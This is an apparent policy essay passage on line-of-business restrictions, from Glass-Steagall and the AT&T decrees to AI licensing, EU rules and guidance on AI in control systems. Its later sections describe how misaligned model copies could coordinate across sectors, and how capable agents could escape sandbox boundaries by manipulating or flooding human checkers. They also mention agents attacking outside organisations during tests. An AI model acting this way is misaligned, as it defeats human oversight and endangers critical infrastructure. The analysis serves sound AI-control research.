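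Walmart's failure suggests that the barriers lasted partly because a firm's competitors often want to keep it out. A securities industry group brought the 1971 case against the Comptroller. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *How the Bank Holding Company Act helped shape modern banking consolidation* argues that rival firms also pushed for action against large banking organisations before the 1956 Act. The institute, which campaigns for free markets, counts this against the Act, but such opposition helps a barrier last, because competitors watch for breaches and can afford lawyers. This protection depends on competitors staying opposed. By the late 1990s many securities firms and insurers wanted to combine with banks themselves, so Glass-Steagall lost some of its strongest defenders.

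The separation also seemed inefficient. In the 1970s, inflation pushed market interest rates far above the legal cap on what banks could pay depositors. Savers moved their money to funds run by securities firms, while large companies borrowed in the securities markets. Banks barred from the securities business lost these customers and had no securities income to offset bad loans. Canada never separated banking from securities in the American way, and its banks came through both the 1930s and 2008 in better condition than American banks.

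The original case for the 1933 law has also been criticized. *The Glass–Steagall Act* (Michel 2016), written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, argues that Congress had very little evidence that banks' securities business had caused the trouble. *Is the Glass-Steagall Act Justified?* (Kroszner and Rajan 1994) had already tested part of the case for the law by comparing securities that banks and their affiliates underwrote in the 1920s with similar ones from independent investment banks. The banks' securities defaulted less often, which is evidence against the idea that banks routinely sold their worst securities to the public.

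The financial crisis of 2008 revived the argument for separation. Some critics blame the 1999 repeal for causing or worsening the crisis. McDonald (2016), writing for the Cato Institute, rejects this and says the repeal followed decades of gradual change. Glass-Steagall would not have stopped Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, two investment banks at the centre of the crisis, from making the investments they did. The longer record doesn't settle whether separation makes banking safer, partly because the 1933 law also created federal deposit insurance, which is a more direct explanation for why bank runs became rarer afterwards.

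People with nothing to gain supported the efficiency argument for the securities business. The argument is weaker for physical commodities, where the Fed asked Congress to close two of the openings and the firms that used them opposed tighter limits. Regulatory capture explains more there, although the evidence is still indirect.

Britain's ring-fence is harder to judge. An independent panel concluded in 2022 that its benefits were likely to shrink as other rules made it easier to wind up a failing bank. Penn (2026) argues similarly in *UK Ring-fencing Reform* and adds that the ring-fence diverts investment from the wider economy. His law firm, A&O Shearman, advises many large companies, which is a reason to check his figures but does not make him wrong. Officials who want to judge the ring-fence's efficiency have to rely partly on the banks, which know most about its costs but would benefit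 from loosening it.

They also have to compare different kinds of evidence. Banks can report the cost of a barrier every year, and the Treasury can put a figure, such as £80 billion, on removing part of it. The benefit appears only in a crisis that may be decades away, and even then people may disagree about whether the barrier would have helped, as they did after 2008.

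## The Bell System's confinement to telephone service

A court can keep a powerful company out of new markets while leaving it in control of its old one. For forty years US courts did this to American Telephone and Telegraph (AT&T) and the companies it owned, known together as the Bell System. They used consent decrees, which are settlements that the government and a company negotiate and a judge makes binding. The first dated from 1956, and another replaced it in 1982. These decrees covered one group of companies, whereas the bank rules covered a whole industry. Judges sometimes had to decide product by product what the Bell companies could sell.

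### What AT&T kept and gave up in 1956

In the mid-1950s AT&T's companies controlled 85% of local telephone facilities in the US and 98% of long-distance ones, according to *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017). They bought their equipment from another AT&T subsidiary, Western Electric, which made over 90% of the country's telephone equipment. AT&T also had Bell Laboratories, where researchers had invented the transistor.

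The government sued in 1949. It asked the court to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split Western Electric into three companies, according to History of Computer Communications, an online history. It also asked the court to make AT&T buy its equipment through competitive bidding and license its patents to anyone who applied.

The government settled for much less. The Defense Department depended on Bell Laboratories for military research and lobbied against a break-up. The attorney general invited AT&T to suggest concessions that would do it "no real injury", and AT&T offered to license its patents.

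Under the 1956 decree, AT&T kept Western Electric, the laboratories and its telephone companies. In return, it had to stay out of every business except communications services whose charges were open to public regulation. Western Electric could make only the kinds of equipment the Bell companies used. The decree made exceptions for government work, directory advertising, services "incidental" to telephone service, and the artificial larynx, a device for people who have lost their voice. Western Electric had to sell Westrex, a subsidiary that supplied sound-recording equipment to film studios and had sales of $16 million in 1955, according to the trade magazine Broadcasting Telecasting.

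The ban was meant to stop AT&T from using telephone revenue to subsidize other products. Regulators let AT&T charge enough for telephone service to cover its costs and earn a profit, so if it had also sold computers, it could have hidden some of their cost in telephone bills and undercut other computer makers. Stanley Barnes, the government's chief antitrust official at the time, thought that confining AT&T to a regulated market would prevent excessive prices and stop it from shutting out other suppliers. A House subcommittee disagreed, and in 1959 it called the decree "devoid of merit" because the Bell companies could go on buying everything from Western Electric.

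AT&T's managers did not think giving up computers was very significant, according to an essay on the history site Bunk. It became significant as the computer industry grew. Bell Laboratories developed the Unix operating system in 1969, but AT&T licensed it cheaply to universities instead of building a software business around it. The decree kept AT&T out of the computer market for a quarter century. It had little effect on AT&T's position in telephones. At the end of 1973, the Bell companies still served about 82% of US telephones, according to a complaint the U.S. Department of Justice filed the following year.

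### Who used the patents

AT&T had to license the 7,820 patents it already held, about 1.3% of all US patents in force, to almost any applicant for free. It could charge a reasonable fee for later patents. Watzinger and colleagues used this requirement to test whether a dominant firm's patents hold back other inventors.

New patents cite the earlier ones they build on, so the researchers counted how often other companies cited Bell's. They compared 4,533 Bell patents from before the lawsuit with about 70,000 patents from other owners, matched by year, technical class and number of citations up to 1949. The two groups gained citations at almost the same rate until 1954. Bell's patents pulled ahead in 1955, after AT&T had offered to license them, and the gap closed around 1960, when the average Bell patent in the sample expired.

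Between 1955 and 1960, other companies cited a typical Bell patent about 0.135 times a year, 17% more than the estimated 0.115 without the decree. Young, small companies and individual inventors accounted for about 70% of the increase. General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse, which could not use the free licences because they already had patent agreements with AT&T, did not cite Bell patents more often. This makes it less likely that a general surge of interest in these technologies caused the increase.

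Almost none of the increase came from telephone equipment, the market at issue in the lawsuit, although 42% of Bell's patents had their main use there. A rival could now build a telephone with Bell's technology, but it had few potential customers because the Bell companies bought from Western Electric and refused to connect anyone else's telephones. The researchers conclude that free licences do not open a market if the dominant firm still controls access to customers. In the journal version, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) also found a lasting increase in innovation only outside telecommunications.

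Citations are a rough measure, partly because patent examiners add some of them. The effect of the licences is also hard to separate from that of the ban on new businesses. A small electronics firm that used a Bell patent after 1956 knew that AT&T could not enter its market, which may have encouraged the firm to invest. AT&T shifted its research towards telecommunications, the only business it could still pursue.

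### When telephones met computers

In 1956 it was fairly easy to tell telephone service from computing, because people brought their work to a computer in a particular room. By the late 1960s, customers were sending work to distant computers over telephone lines, and AT&T was using computers to run its own network. A service that stored a message and delivered it an hour later could count as communication or as computing.

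The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates interstate telephone service, tried to separate communications from data processing in a series of proceedings called the Computer Inquiries. Under its 1971 decision, it would regulate communications but not data processing. Large telephone companies could sell data processing only through a separate subsidiary, and the 1956 decree barred AT&T from selling it at all. The FCC had to judge mixed services case by case. For example, it let AT&T offer the Dataspeed 40/4, a terminal with a screen and some computing ability of its own, as a communications product over IBM's objection.

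The FCC drew a new line in 1980. A basic service carried information without changing it, while an enhanced service used a computer to alter or store the information, or let customers work with stored information. The FCC stopped setting prices for enhanced services and for equipment on customers' premises, such as telephones and terminals. It also decided that AT&T could sell both, through what it called a fully separated subsidiary. This company had to:

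- have its own officers, staff, marketing and software;
- work in separate premises and run its enhanced services on its own computers;
- own no transmission lines, and get access to AT&T's network on the same terms as everyone else.

The Justice Department objected that this would violate the 1956 decree, which allowed only services whose charges were "subject to public regulation". AT&T risked violating an FCC order if it stayed out of the new businesses and the decree if it entered them, so it asked the court to settle the matter.

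Vincent Biunno, the judge who now supervised the decree, ruled for AT&T. He reasoned in *United States v. Western Elec. Co., Inc* (Biunno, 1981) that the FCC still had the power to regulate these charges, even if it chose to rely on competition to keep them reasonable. He also rejected the idea that the decree had frozen AT&T's business as it stood in 1956. If it had, Western Electric could not have made electronic exchanges or optical fibre.

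Biunno used a smoke alarm to show how hard it was to tell which products the decree allowed AT&T to sell. An alarm that only makes a noise might fall outside the permitted businesses. If someone wires the same alarm to the telephone network so that it can signal the fire station, it becomes a communications terminal, and AT&T could sell it. Whether the alarm is permitted depends on how the customer uses it, which its maker may not know. A general-purpose AI model would raise this problem with each new task.

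His ruling kept the decree from becoming obsolete, but it made the barrier easier to move. If "telephone service" meant whatever the FCC had the power to regulate, the FCC could expand AT&T's permitted business by changing its own rules, without anyone amending the decree.

### The regional companies and their judge

By then the Justice Department was again trying to break up AT&T, in a case it had begun in 1974. New long-distance companies needed Bell's local lines to reach their customers because they could not afford to build their own. The *Supplemented Statement of Mark Rosenblum*, an AT&T lawyer, later listed the government's allegations that the Bell companies had denied competitors access to the local lines or charged them discriminatory prices, negotiated in bad faith, and shifted costs from competitive services to monopoly ones.

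AT&T settled in January 1982. It agreed to give up its local telephone companies, which became seven independent regional companies on 1 January 1984. It kept the long-distance business, Western Electric and most of Bell Laboratories, and it could finally sell computers. The new decree left the local monopolies in place and put the tightest restrictions on the companies that now owned them. Under the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Modification of Final Judgment* (1982), a regional company could not:

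- carry calls over long distances;
- provide information services, which meant storing, processing or supplying information over telephone lines;
- manufacture telephone equipment;
- sell anything else, unless it was a natural monopoly with regulated prices.

The companies could sell telephones that others had made and publish printed directories such as the Yellow Pages. They could not offer the same listings online, because that would have been an information service, which they were barred from providing. AT&T had one separate restriction, a ban on electronic publishing over its own lines for at least seven years.

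To have a restriction lifted, a regional company had to show the court that there was "no substantial possibility" that it could use its monopoly to hinder competition in the market it wanted to enter. Harold Greene, the judge who had approved the decree, heard these requests for more than a decade, and by the early 1990s a request could take years. Companies asked to invest in property, lease equipment and work abroad. In 1987 Greene dropped the general ban on unrelated businesses, and the next year he let the companies offer voicemail. Disputes over the decree kept reaching the appeals court, where Judge Edwards opened a 1990 opinion by noting that the court was "again called upon" to review an interpretation of it.

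In 1987 Greene refused to lift the ban on information services, although the Justice Department by then favoured lifting it. In 1990 the appeals court told him to reconsider under a more lenient test, since none of the parties to the decree opposed the change. Newspaper publishers, who were not parties, did oppose it because they feared losing advertising to the telephone companies. Greene lifted the ban in July 1991 and wrote that he would have kept it if the choice had been his.

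Congress then began to take over. The House Judiciary Committee's *Antitrust and Communications Reform Act of 1994* (1994) describes a bill that would have superseded the decree. The bill passed the House but not the Senate. The *Telecommunications Act of 1996* then replaced the decree. It let the regional companies sell long-distance service outside their own regions immediately. To sell it within their regions, they had to open their local networks to competitors and get the FCC's approval. Greene formally ended the decree that April in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Order* (1996), which also dismissed the pending motions as moot.

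The first approval, for New York, came in December 1999, and by the end of 2003 the companies had approval in every state they served. In 2005 SBC, one of the seven regional companies, bought AT&T and took its name. One company again provided both local and long-distance service, although mobile phones and cable networks now gave many customers an alternative.

The break-up seems to have done more for innovation in telecommunications than the free patent licences, which had made almost no difference there. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) found that US inventors' telecommunications patents rose by 19% after the break-up, driven by companies outside the old Bell System. Bell's successors took out fewer patents, but their number of top inventions did not fall. The break-up may not explain the whole increase, because electronics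 were getting cheaper and new firms had already begun to enter the industry.

### Coal railways and power companies

Congress had imposed a similar restriction on railways in 1906. Around 1900, several railways owned coal mines and also carried coal for competing mines, which they could overcharge or leave short of wagons. The 1906 law barred railways from carrying goods that they had produced or owned, except timber and supplies for their own use. In 1909 the Supreme Court read the ban narrowly. A railway could still carry coal from a company in which it held shares, or coal that it had mined but sold before loading. Later rulings went against railways that ran a supposedly separate coal company as part of the same business.

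The Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 dealt with groups that had bought electricity and gas companies all over the country. Some of these groups had charged their own subsidiaries inflated fees, and several collapsed in the Depression. The Act generally limited each group to one connected utility system and to businesses closely related to running it. The Securities and Exchange Commission spent years making the groups sell holdings that fell outside these limits. By 1982 it thought this work was done and recommended repealing the Act, but Congress did not do so until 2005.

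| Restriction | How long it lasted | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Railways carrying their own goods, 1906 | Almost 90 years | Congress dropped it when it abolished the railway regulator |
| Utility holding companies, 1935 | About 70 years | Congress repealed it in 2005, with effect from 2006 |
| AT&T's confinement to communications, 1956 | 26 years | AT&T accepted a break-up and won its release |
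| Limits on the regional telephone companies, 1982 | 13 years | Congress replaced them with the 1996 Act |

The two older restrictions may have lasted longer because a ton of coal and a power line are easier to identify than an information service. Another possible reason is that they were laws, which only Congress could repeal, whereas the parties to a decree can ask a judge to change it. Four cases are too few to tell which explanation matters more. The length of time a restriction lasted also doesn't prove that it worked. By 1995 railways faced competition from trucks, and the ban mattered much less than it had in 1906.

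### Rules of conduct for Google

Recent antitrust cases against large technology companies have mostly ended in rules of conduct. In September 2025 a US judge required Google to share search data with competitors but did not make it sell its Chrome browser. Google is appealing, according to Marketing Brew's *Google won’t have to sell off ad exchange in ad-tech monopoly case*.

A case about online advertising came closer to a break-up. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had illegally monopolised the market for ad servers, the software that websites use to manage their advertising space, and the market for exchanges that auction the space. Google had tied its ad server to its exchange, AdX. The government wanted Google to sell AdX, arguing that Google could otherwise keep exploiting its control of the whole chain between advertisers and websites (Montoya, 2026, *A Deep Dive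 into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*).

Brinkema refused to order Google to sell AdX in September 2026. The National Law Review's *Court Declines to Order AdX Divestiture in Google Ad Tech Case* explains that earlier case law requires a "significant causal connection" between a company's illegal conduct and its monopoly before a court breaks it up, and the government had not shown one. She had also raised practical doubts during the trial, according to Digiday's *Why Google’s ad business escaped a breakup*. No buyer seemed credible, the market was changing too fast to predict, and appeals could have delayed a sale for years, while rules of conduct could start to work within a year. The government also argued that Google could not be trusted to run AdX fairly, but Brinkema wrote that "lack of trust alone" could not justify a sale, as quoted in The National Law Review's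 *Google Keeps AdX as Court Orders Behavioral Remedies in Ad-Tech Antitrust Case*.

Google must send live bids from AdX to competing ad servers on the same terms as to its own. It must also give websites data showing why each ad won. A monitor will have access to Google's documents, staff and source code. The rules will run for six years, although the government had asked for 15, according to The Indian Express' *Google should relax ad tech rules, appoint antitrust monitor, US judge finds*. Google plans to appeal the finding that its ad server broke the law.

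These rules address the weakness that Watzinger and colleagues found in the 1956 decree. AT&T's rivals got its technology but not its customers, whereas competing ad servers will get bids from the advertisers who use AdX. But Google still owns both products and will gain if the rules work badly.

European authorities also rely mainly on rules of conduct. The EU's Digital Markets Act sets such rules for the largest platforms, and in April 2025 the European Commission fined Apple and Meta under it without trying to break up either company. On advertising, the Commission has gone further than the American court. It considers the sale of part of Google's services the only way to fix the same conduct, according to Constantin (2026), in *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange*, but no sale has been completed.

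### The cost of keeping the boundary up to date

Confining a company can deprive customers of useful services. The regional companies already ran the exchanges that handled their customers' calls, but they had to wait four years for permission to offer voicemail. A fully separated subsidiary also has to duplicate staff, software and buildings, and nobody has a reliable total for such costs. ProMarket's *When Considering Breaking Up Big Tech We Should Look Back to AT&T* (2023) notes that break-ups could be enormously expensive but that there is little evidence on how their costs and benefits compare.

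Some of the opportunities a company loses may be worth less than it expects. Once AT&T was free to sell computers, it bought the computer maker NCR in 1991 for about $7.4 billion. The business lost money, and AT&T spun it off five years later. By then AT&T no longer had a local monopoly to support a computer business, which fits the theory that the monopoly had been the main danger.

Litigation added to the burden. The two government cases that produced the decrees took about fifteen years in total, and disputes over the decrees' meaning took many more. Regional companies had to plan new products around the court's schedule. Their competitors could oppose requests in court and gain from the delay, even when a request was harmless.

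The supervisor's job was harder still because any definition of the company's domain caused trouble as technology changed. A list of permitted products soon goes out of date and keeps the company from improving its own service. The 1982 waiver test avoided this because it depended on whether a company could use its monopoly to harm competition in the new market, whatever the technology. But someone had to judge this for each request and predict how an unfamiliar market would develop. Greene could do that for seven companies that took months to plan a new service, but he could hardly have done it for a business that changed what it did every day.

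Rules of conduct need a definition as well. Brinkema's order covers display advertising on the open web, where she found illegal conduct. Google's exchange and ad server also handle video ads and ads in mobile apps. If advertisers move their money to those formats, the monitor may supervise a shrinking part of the business.

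## Licences that limit an AI system to one use

Courts could confine AT&T to telephone service because their orders named the company. Present rules on AI seldom name a model. When a company needs official permission to use AI, or has to meet special conditions, these usually attach to something else:

- a product, such as a program that looks for signs of stroke on brain scans;
- an operator, such as a securities firm or the owner of a nuclear power station;
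- an intended use, such as deciding who gets a loan.

The AI model inside a licensed product generally has no licence of its own. A developer can sell the same model to a medical company that needs clearance for its product and to an office that needs no clearance. If a regulator withdrew the medical product's clearance, the office would keep its copy of the model.

### Medical devices and intended use

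In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to clear or approve many medical devices, including diagnostic software, before a manufacturer can sell them. The most common route is 510(k) clearance, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market and has the same intended use. For example, a manufacturer with clearance for software that flags possible strokes on scans, so that a specialist looks at them sooner, has to go back to the FDA before selling it for finding tumours.

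A manufacturer also normally needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This is awkward for manufacturers that want to retrain their software every few months. In 2022 Congress therefore allowed the FDA to approve changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what could go wrong. With an approved plan, it could retrain the stroke software on images from a new brand of scanner, provided accuracy stayed above an agreed level. Under FDA guidance, such changes should keep the device within its intended use, so the manufacturer can't use a plan to turn the stroke software into a tumour detector.

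Of the rules described here, FDA clearance of medical devices comes closest to licensing an AI system for a single job, but it has large gaps. Doctors may use a cleared device for purposes the FDA has not reviewed. A 2016 law also removed some software from the definition of a medical device, including programs for hospital administration and certain tools whose reasoning a doctor can check. The developer of a general chatbot that makes no medical claims usually doesn't need clearance, even if doctors regularly ask it about their patients.

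The FDA's reviewers assess whether a device is safe and effective for patients, not whether the system could gain power elsewhere. A model's skill at hacking or trading is irrelevant to their review unless it affects the device.

### High-risk uses and general-purpose models in the EU

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has separate rules for uses and for models. Its list of high-risk uses includes screening job applicants, assessing people's creditworthiness and acting as a safety component in the supply of water, gas or electricity. AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as lifts, can also count as high-risk. The provider of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, keep records, make human oversight possible and meet standards of accuracy and security. For most of the listed uses, the provider itself checks and declares that the system meets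 the rules, and no authority issues a licence.

Judge Biunno's smoke alarm became a communications product only when a customer wired it to the telephone network, and its maker might never find out. The AI Act deals with this problem by shifting responsibility to the company that changes the use. If a bank adapts a general chatbot to score loan applicants, the bank becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with a provider's duties, so the chatbot's developer doesn't have to foresee every use. But the bank has to recognise that its new use is high-risk. The Act also has exceptions for some narrow or preparatory tasks, which gives a company that wants to avoid the duties a reason to describe its system's work as preparation.

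Developers of general-purpose models have had their own duties since August 2025, which include giving technical information to companies that build on their models and publishing a summary of the training data. Stricter duties apply to models that pose systemic risk, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations does. Developers of these models must test for systemic risks and reduce them, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice from 2025 lists loss of control among these risks.

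The duties apply to a model in every sector where it is used, but they do not limit it to a single sector. A developer that complies may sell the same model to hospitals, banks and grid companies.

The rules for high-risk uses were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For more than a year, developers will have duties for their general-purpose models, while companies that put those models to high-risk uses will not yet have to meet the Act's main requirements. Laws on banking or product safety will still apply to those companies.

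### Human control of nuclear weapons

The AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military or national security purposes. The best-known limit on military AI concerns nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France said they would keep human control over decisions to use them. In its Nuclear Posture Review that year, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

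These are political statements, so no court can enforce them and a later government could drop them without breaking a treaty. They also include no inspections. American law goes slightly further. The defence act for 2025 declares it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear orders. A 2023 bill that would have denied funding for autonomous nuclear launches did not pass.

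The 2024 statement also lets AI influence the decision, because it does not mention software that interprets radar signals or recommends targets. If such software reported an attack that was not happening, a president with a few minutes to respond would still make the decision, but based on that false report. The American promise of 2022 covers more of these uses because it includes actions that inform the president.

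Even so, governments may keep these commitments better than they keep many binding rules, since few leaders want to give up control of their own arsenals. That motive is strongest for the launch order itself and weaker for the warning and planning systems, where faster analysis could look like an advantage and leaders would not feel they had handed over the decision.

### Advice on AI in control systems

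Nine agencies from seven countries, including CISA, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* in December 2025 as joint guidance for power stations, water plants and factories. The guidance keeps much of the older separation between operational technology, which controls physical equipment, and IT. In its examples, small predictive models run near the machinery, where they might detect early signs of a fault, while large language models, the kind behind chatbots, mostly run in the business network on data exported from the plant.

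The agencies prefer designs in which the plant pushes selected data out, so that the AI system never needs standing access to the control network. If the data has to reach the business network, they recommend sending it one way through a monitored holding area. The utility's trading agent, for example, could receive an hourly summary of each power station's condition without having a connection through which to send anything back.

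They also advise operators to:

- limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop;
- keep a way to return to ordinary automation or manual control;
- ask suppliers whether a device's AI features work without an internet connection, and insist on being able to switch them off;
- log an AI system's actions under an identity of its own, separate from those of staff and ordinary machines.

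The agencies write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these plants. They also worry that staff who rely on AI will lose the skills they need to run equipment by hand, as operators did to shorten the outages in Ukraine.

They also warn that if a company trains a model on readings such as pressure or voltage, traces of those readings may stay in the model long after the plant would have deleted them. Suppose a grid company lets its supplier train on the grid's operating data, and the supplier then uses the improved model for other customers. A network diagram would not show this transfer, and a firewall would have no message to block, because the information would have left inside the model.

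The document states that all of its advice is voluntary. An operator could ignore it and connect a language model directly to its controllers, unless another rule, such as NERC's for the high-voltage grid, prevented this. CISA and its partners also note that current international AI standards were written mostly for IT, so an operator that wants to follow a technical standard may not find one that fits its plant.

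ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, reports that CISA and several departments published further guidance on zero trust for OT in April 2026, and that the National Security Agency (NSA) followed with a document for defence and national security systems. The NSA warns that attackers are using AI to automate their search for targets.

### One model in a hospital, a trading firm and a grid company

Suppose a developer sells one general-purpose model to three American customers. A medical software company builds it into an FDA-cleared product that drafts reports on chest scans for a hospital. A trading firm uses it to prepare electricity bids. A grid operator uses it to suggest when to take lines out of service for repair, and an engineer approves each suggestion. The developer also sells the model in Europe and so has duties under the AI Act.

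| Authority | What it can see | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| FDA | The scan product, its intended use, its test results and any plan for changes | The model's work outside medicine |
| FERC, as market regulator | Bids and trades, and the firm's records if it investigates | That the model behind the bids also advises the grid operator |
| NERC | Who has electronic access to important control systems | Which model produced the advice that an authorised engineer followed |
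| European Commission | The developer's tests of the model, and serious incidents the developer reports | Most of what the model does for each customer |

If each customer runs a separate copy with no shared memory, the model's position in the hospital gives it no power over the grid. The hospital copy has no access to the grid's repair schedule and cannot send commands to its circuit breakers. Sector rules help maintain this separation by requiring each customer to protect its own records and systems.

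All three customers still depend on the same developer, which might release a new version that has picked up an unwanted behaviour in training, such as sounding more certain when a person is about to check its work. The hospital would get wrong reports that doctors are less likely to question. The trading firm would lose money on bad forecasts, and the engineer would approve a repair when the line was needed to keep the grid running. Each customer would probably look for a fault in its own setup. The medical company might hold back the new version until it had passed the tests in its FDA plan, while the trading firm could have installed it overnight.

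A misaligned model could have the same unintended aims in all three places. The copies could act on those aims without exchanging messages, although coordinating would be harder without some connection between them. The customers might provide that connection themselves, for example by signing up for a service that lets one company's AI agent hire another's. The trading copy could then query the grid copy about which power lines would be out next week.

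None of these authorities is responsible for listing every critical organisation that depends on the model, or for comparing its faults across sectors. The European Commission is best placed to do this, but it relies on the developer to report incidents, and the developer may never hear that a hospital and a grid operator had similar trouble in the same month. None of these rules stops the developer from supplying all three, though a line-of-business restriction could.

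### What financial authorities see of their suppliers

Financial authorities have started to look at this kind of dependence, though only for the firms they oversee. In early 2025 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities but cannot bind them, asked its members how they monitored AI. It received 28 responses, one from an international organisation and the rest from authorities in 19 jurisdictions. The FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) describes this monitoring as at an early stage. Many authorities ask firms which outside AI suppliers they use, but only a few ask how critical those services are.

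A bank that uses a chatbot depends on several layers of suppliers, who provide the chips, the cloud computing, the training data, the model and the finished application. The market for specialised chips is the most concentrated, and a few companies also dominate cloud computing. Some suppliers now sell several layers together. A bank that wants to replace its model might therefore have to replace its cloud service too, and two banks with different applications might rely on the same model.

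The FSB reports that financial firms so far appear to make limited use of generative AI in their critical operations. They could depend less on AI suppliers by using open-weight models, which they can download and run on their own computers. Using more suppliers also helps, but a firm with too many may struggle to manage them.

Authorities know even less about whether AI systems at different firms might all buy or sell at once, and few collect data on it. The report also covers misaligned AI, which it defines more broadly to include systems that break rules because they make things up. It finds that specific warning signs are hard to identify for now.

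Some authorities have powers over the suppliers themselves. In November 2025, EU financial supervisors designated 19 technology companies as critical to the financial sector, which brought them under direct oversight. The list includes Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud businesses, but no company that mainly develops AI models. Britain has a similar regime. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the government for not yet designating any suppliers under that regime, and called for stress tests of how the financial system would cope with an AI-related shock.

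Powers like these let a supervisor trace a bank's dependence to the company that supplies it. The supervisor would find out that forty banks used one cloud service, but not that a grid operator used it too, unless somebody outside finance also asked.

### Specialised systems in place of general agents

If regulators cannot easily limit a general system to one job, developers could build systems that are good at only one. The engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed a version of this idea in 2019, called Comprehensive AI Services. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) summarises it as the view that very advanced abilities are more likely to come from many limited services working together than from a single agent.

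The small predictive models in CISA's guidance are examples of specialised systems. A model that uses vibration readings to predict when a generator will fail cannot write a persuasive email to the control room, however accurate its predictions are. A general model instructed to discuss only generators can still write one, and an unusual request might get it to do so.

According to Carlsmith, specialised systems let companies automate a wide variety of tasks without building one system that can do them all. He also thinks people can more easily predict and correct a less capable system, and that it has more reason to cooperate with them because it would have trouble getting or keeping power on its own. But he expects pressure towards general training, and jobs that cross fields add to it. Planning a hospital's backup power, for example, requires knowledge of both surgery schedules and generators,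 and a single system that has both may do the work better than two that have to exchange information. The specialised systems he describes could also make plans and understand how power would help them, so a narrow system skilled at persuasion might still be dangerous.

Specialised systems may have a price advantage more often than Carlsmith's argument about training suggests. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that the most capable general models cost too much for most tasks, so businesses often choose a cheaper system that is good enough.

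The same paper, however, contains a strong objection to relying on specialisation. Limited agents can do together what none of them can do alone. In one example, a coordinating agent asks a second agent to find company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to analyse them, then combines the results into a financial report. With enough agents and enough different skills, such a network might eventually match an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do any task that people routinely do. The researchers call this a patchwork AGI. It might have no clear starting date and might go unrecognised at first.

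A regulator who had licensed each agent separately could have approved every part of such a network without considering what the parts could do together. The researchers therefore propose barriers between the agents. For example, an agent that runs code could not directly call one that retrieves data, and would have to send its request through a slow, monitored gateway. Each agent would also register a role, which would determine the tools and records it could use. This resembles the segmentation of a plant's network, and it would make the agents slower and therefore less useful. The barriers would also protect less well if all the agents were copies of one model, as the researchers think they may be, because the copies could share a weakness and work together more easily.

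### An agent economy with a controlled boundary

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), another paper by largely the same group, considers how to separate AI agents' dealings with one another from the rest of the economy. It describes a "sandbox economy", a set of digital markets in which agents trade services such as data or computing time. The sandbox's boundary can be permeable, so that money and problems pass easily between the agents' markets and ordinary ones, or impermeable.

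A boundary between AI agents' markets and the wider economy could help contain crashes that happen too fast for people to stop. Automated trading is thought to have contributed to the "flash crash" of 2010, when US share prices collapsed before people could react. Agents that negotiate with one another all day could cause something similar in many markets. If they paid each other in their own currency, and people controlled its exchange for ordinary money, a collapse in the agents' markets might not spread to the wider economy. Researchers have suggested that agents for higher-risk sectors might first have to pass tests in a sealed environment. They also suggest that officials could run small trials, such as having agents manage a university campus's electricity supply.

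The stricter controls that Tomašev and colleagues describe in their later paper would keep the agents' market separate from the open internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure. Agents would get outside information only through approved channels, and a person would check payments, code and messages before they affected anything outside the market.

The proposals have several weaknesses, and the researchers point out most of them. They write that a fully sealed sandbox "would be useless", because the agents are valuable only if their work reaches the outside world. Every channel that lets useful work out could also let harm out, which the later paper calls the leakage problem. A capable system might manipulate the people who check its output. It might also send them so much to check, such as ten thousand payments in an afternoon, that they start approving it without looking.

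The earlier paper proposes that AI overseers handle the volume by watching the market, freezing suspicious transactions and passing only the hardest cases to people. The human reviewers would then depend on those overseers to notice which cases needed review, so an overseer that shared the agents' faults could keep the worst cases from reaching them.

The hardest part may be getting companies to use a boundary at all. According to Tomašev and colleagues, no single actor controls how permeable an agent economy is, because that depends on everyone's choices. They expect a highly permeable economy to emerge by default. A shipping company could restrict its agents to a closed market and pay people to check every contract, but a competitor whose agents booked trucks and paid suppliers directly would deliver sooner. Unless a regulator applied the same rule to both, the first company would have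 a strong reason to open the boundary.

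## AI agents against network boundaries in 2026

The boundaries that Tomašev and colleagues suggest for agent markets exist only as proposals. Most of the direct evidence on whether a network boundary can contain an AI agent dates from 2026. That year, testers had agents attack simulated networks and a laboratory factory, and an intruder used two commercial AI models against a Mexican water utility. AI developers also discovered that their agents had attacked outside organisations during tests.

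### Cooling Tower and Zero Energy

A cyber range is a practice network on which people or AI agents can attempt attacks without harming a real organisation. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new AI models, had two ranges in early 2026. One, The Last Ones, imitates a company's office network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The other, Cooling Tower, focuses on operational technology (OT) but also has office sections that an attacker must deal with.

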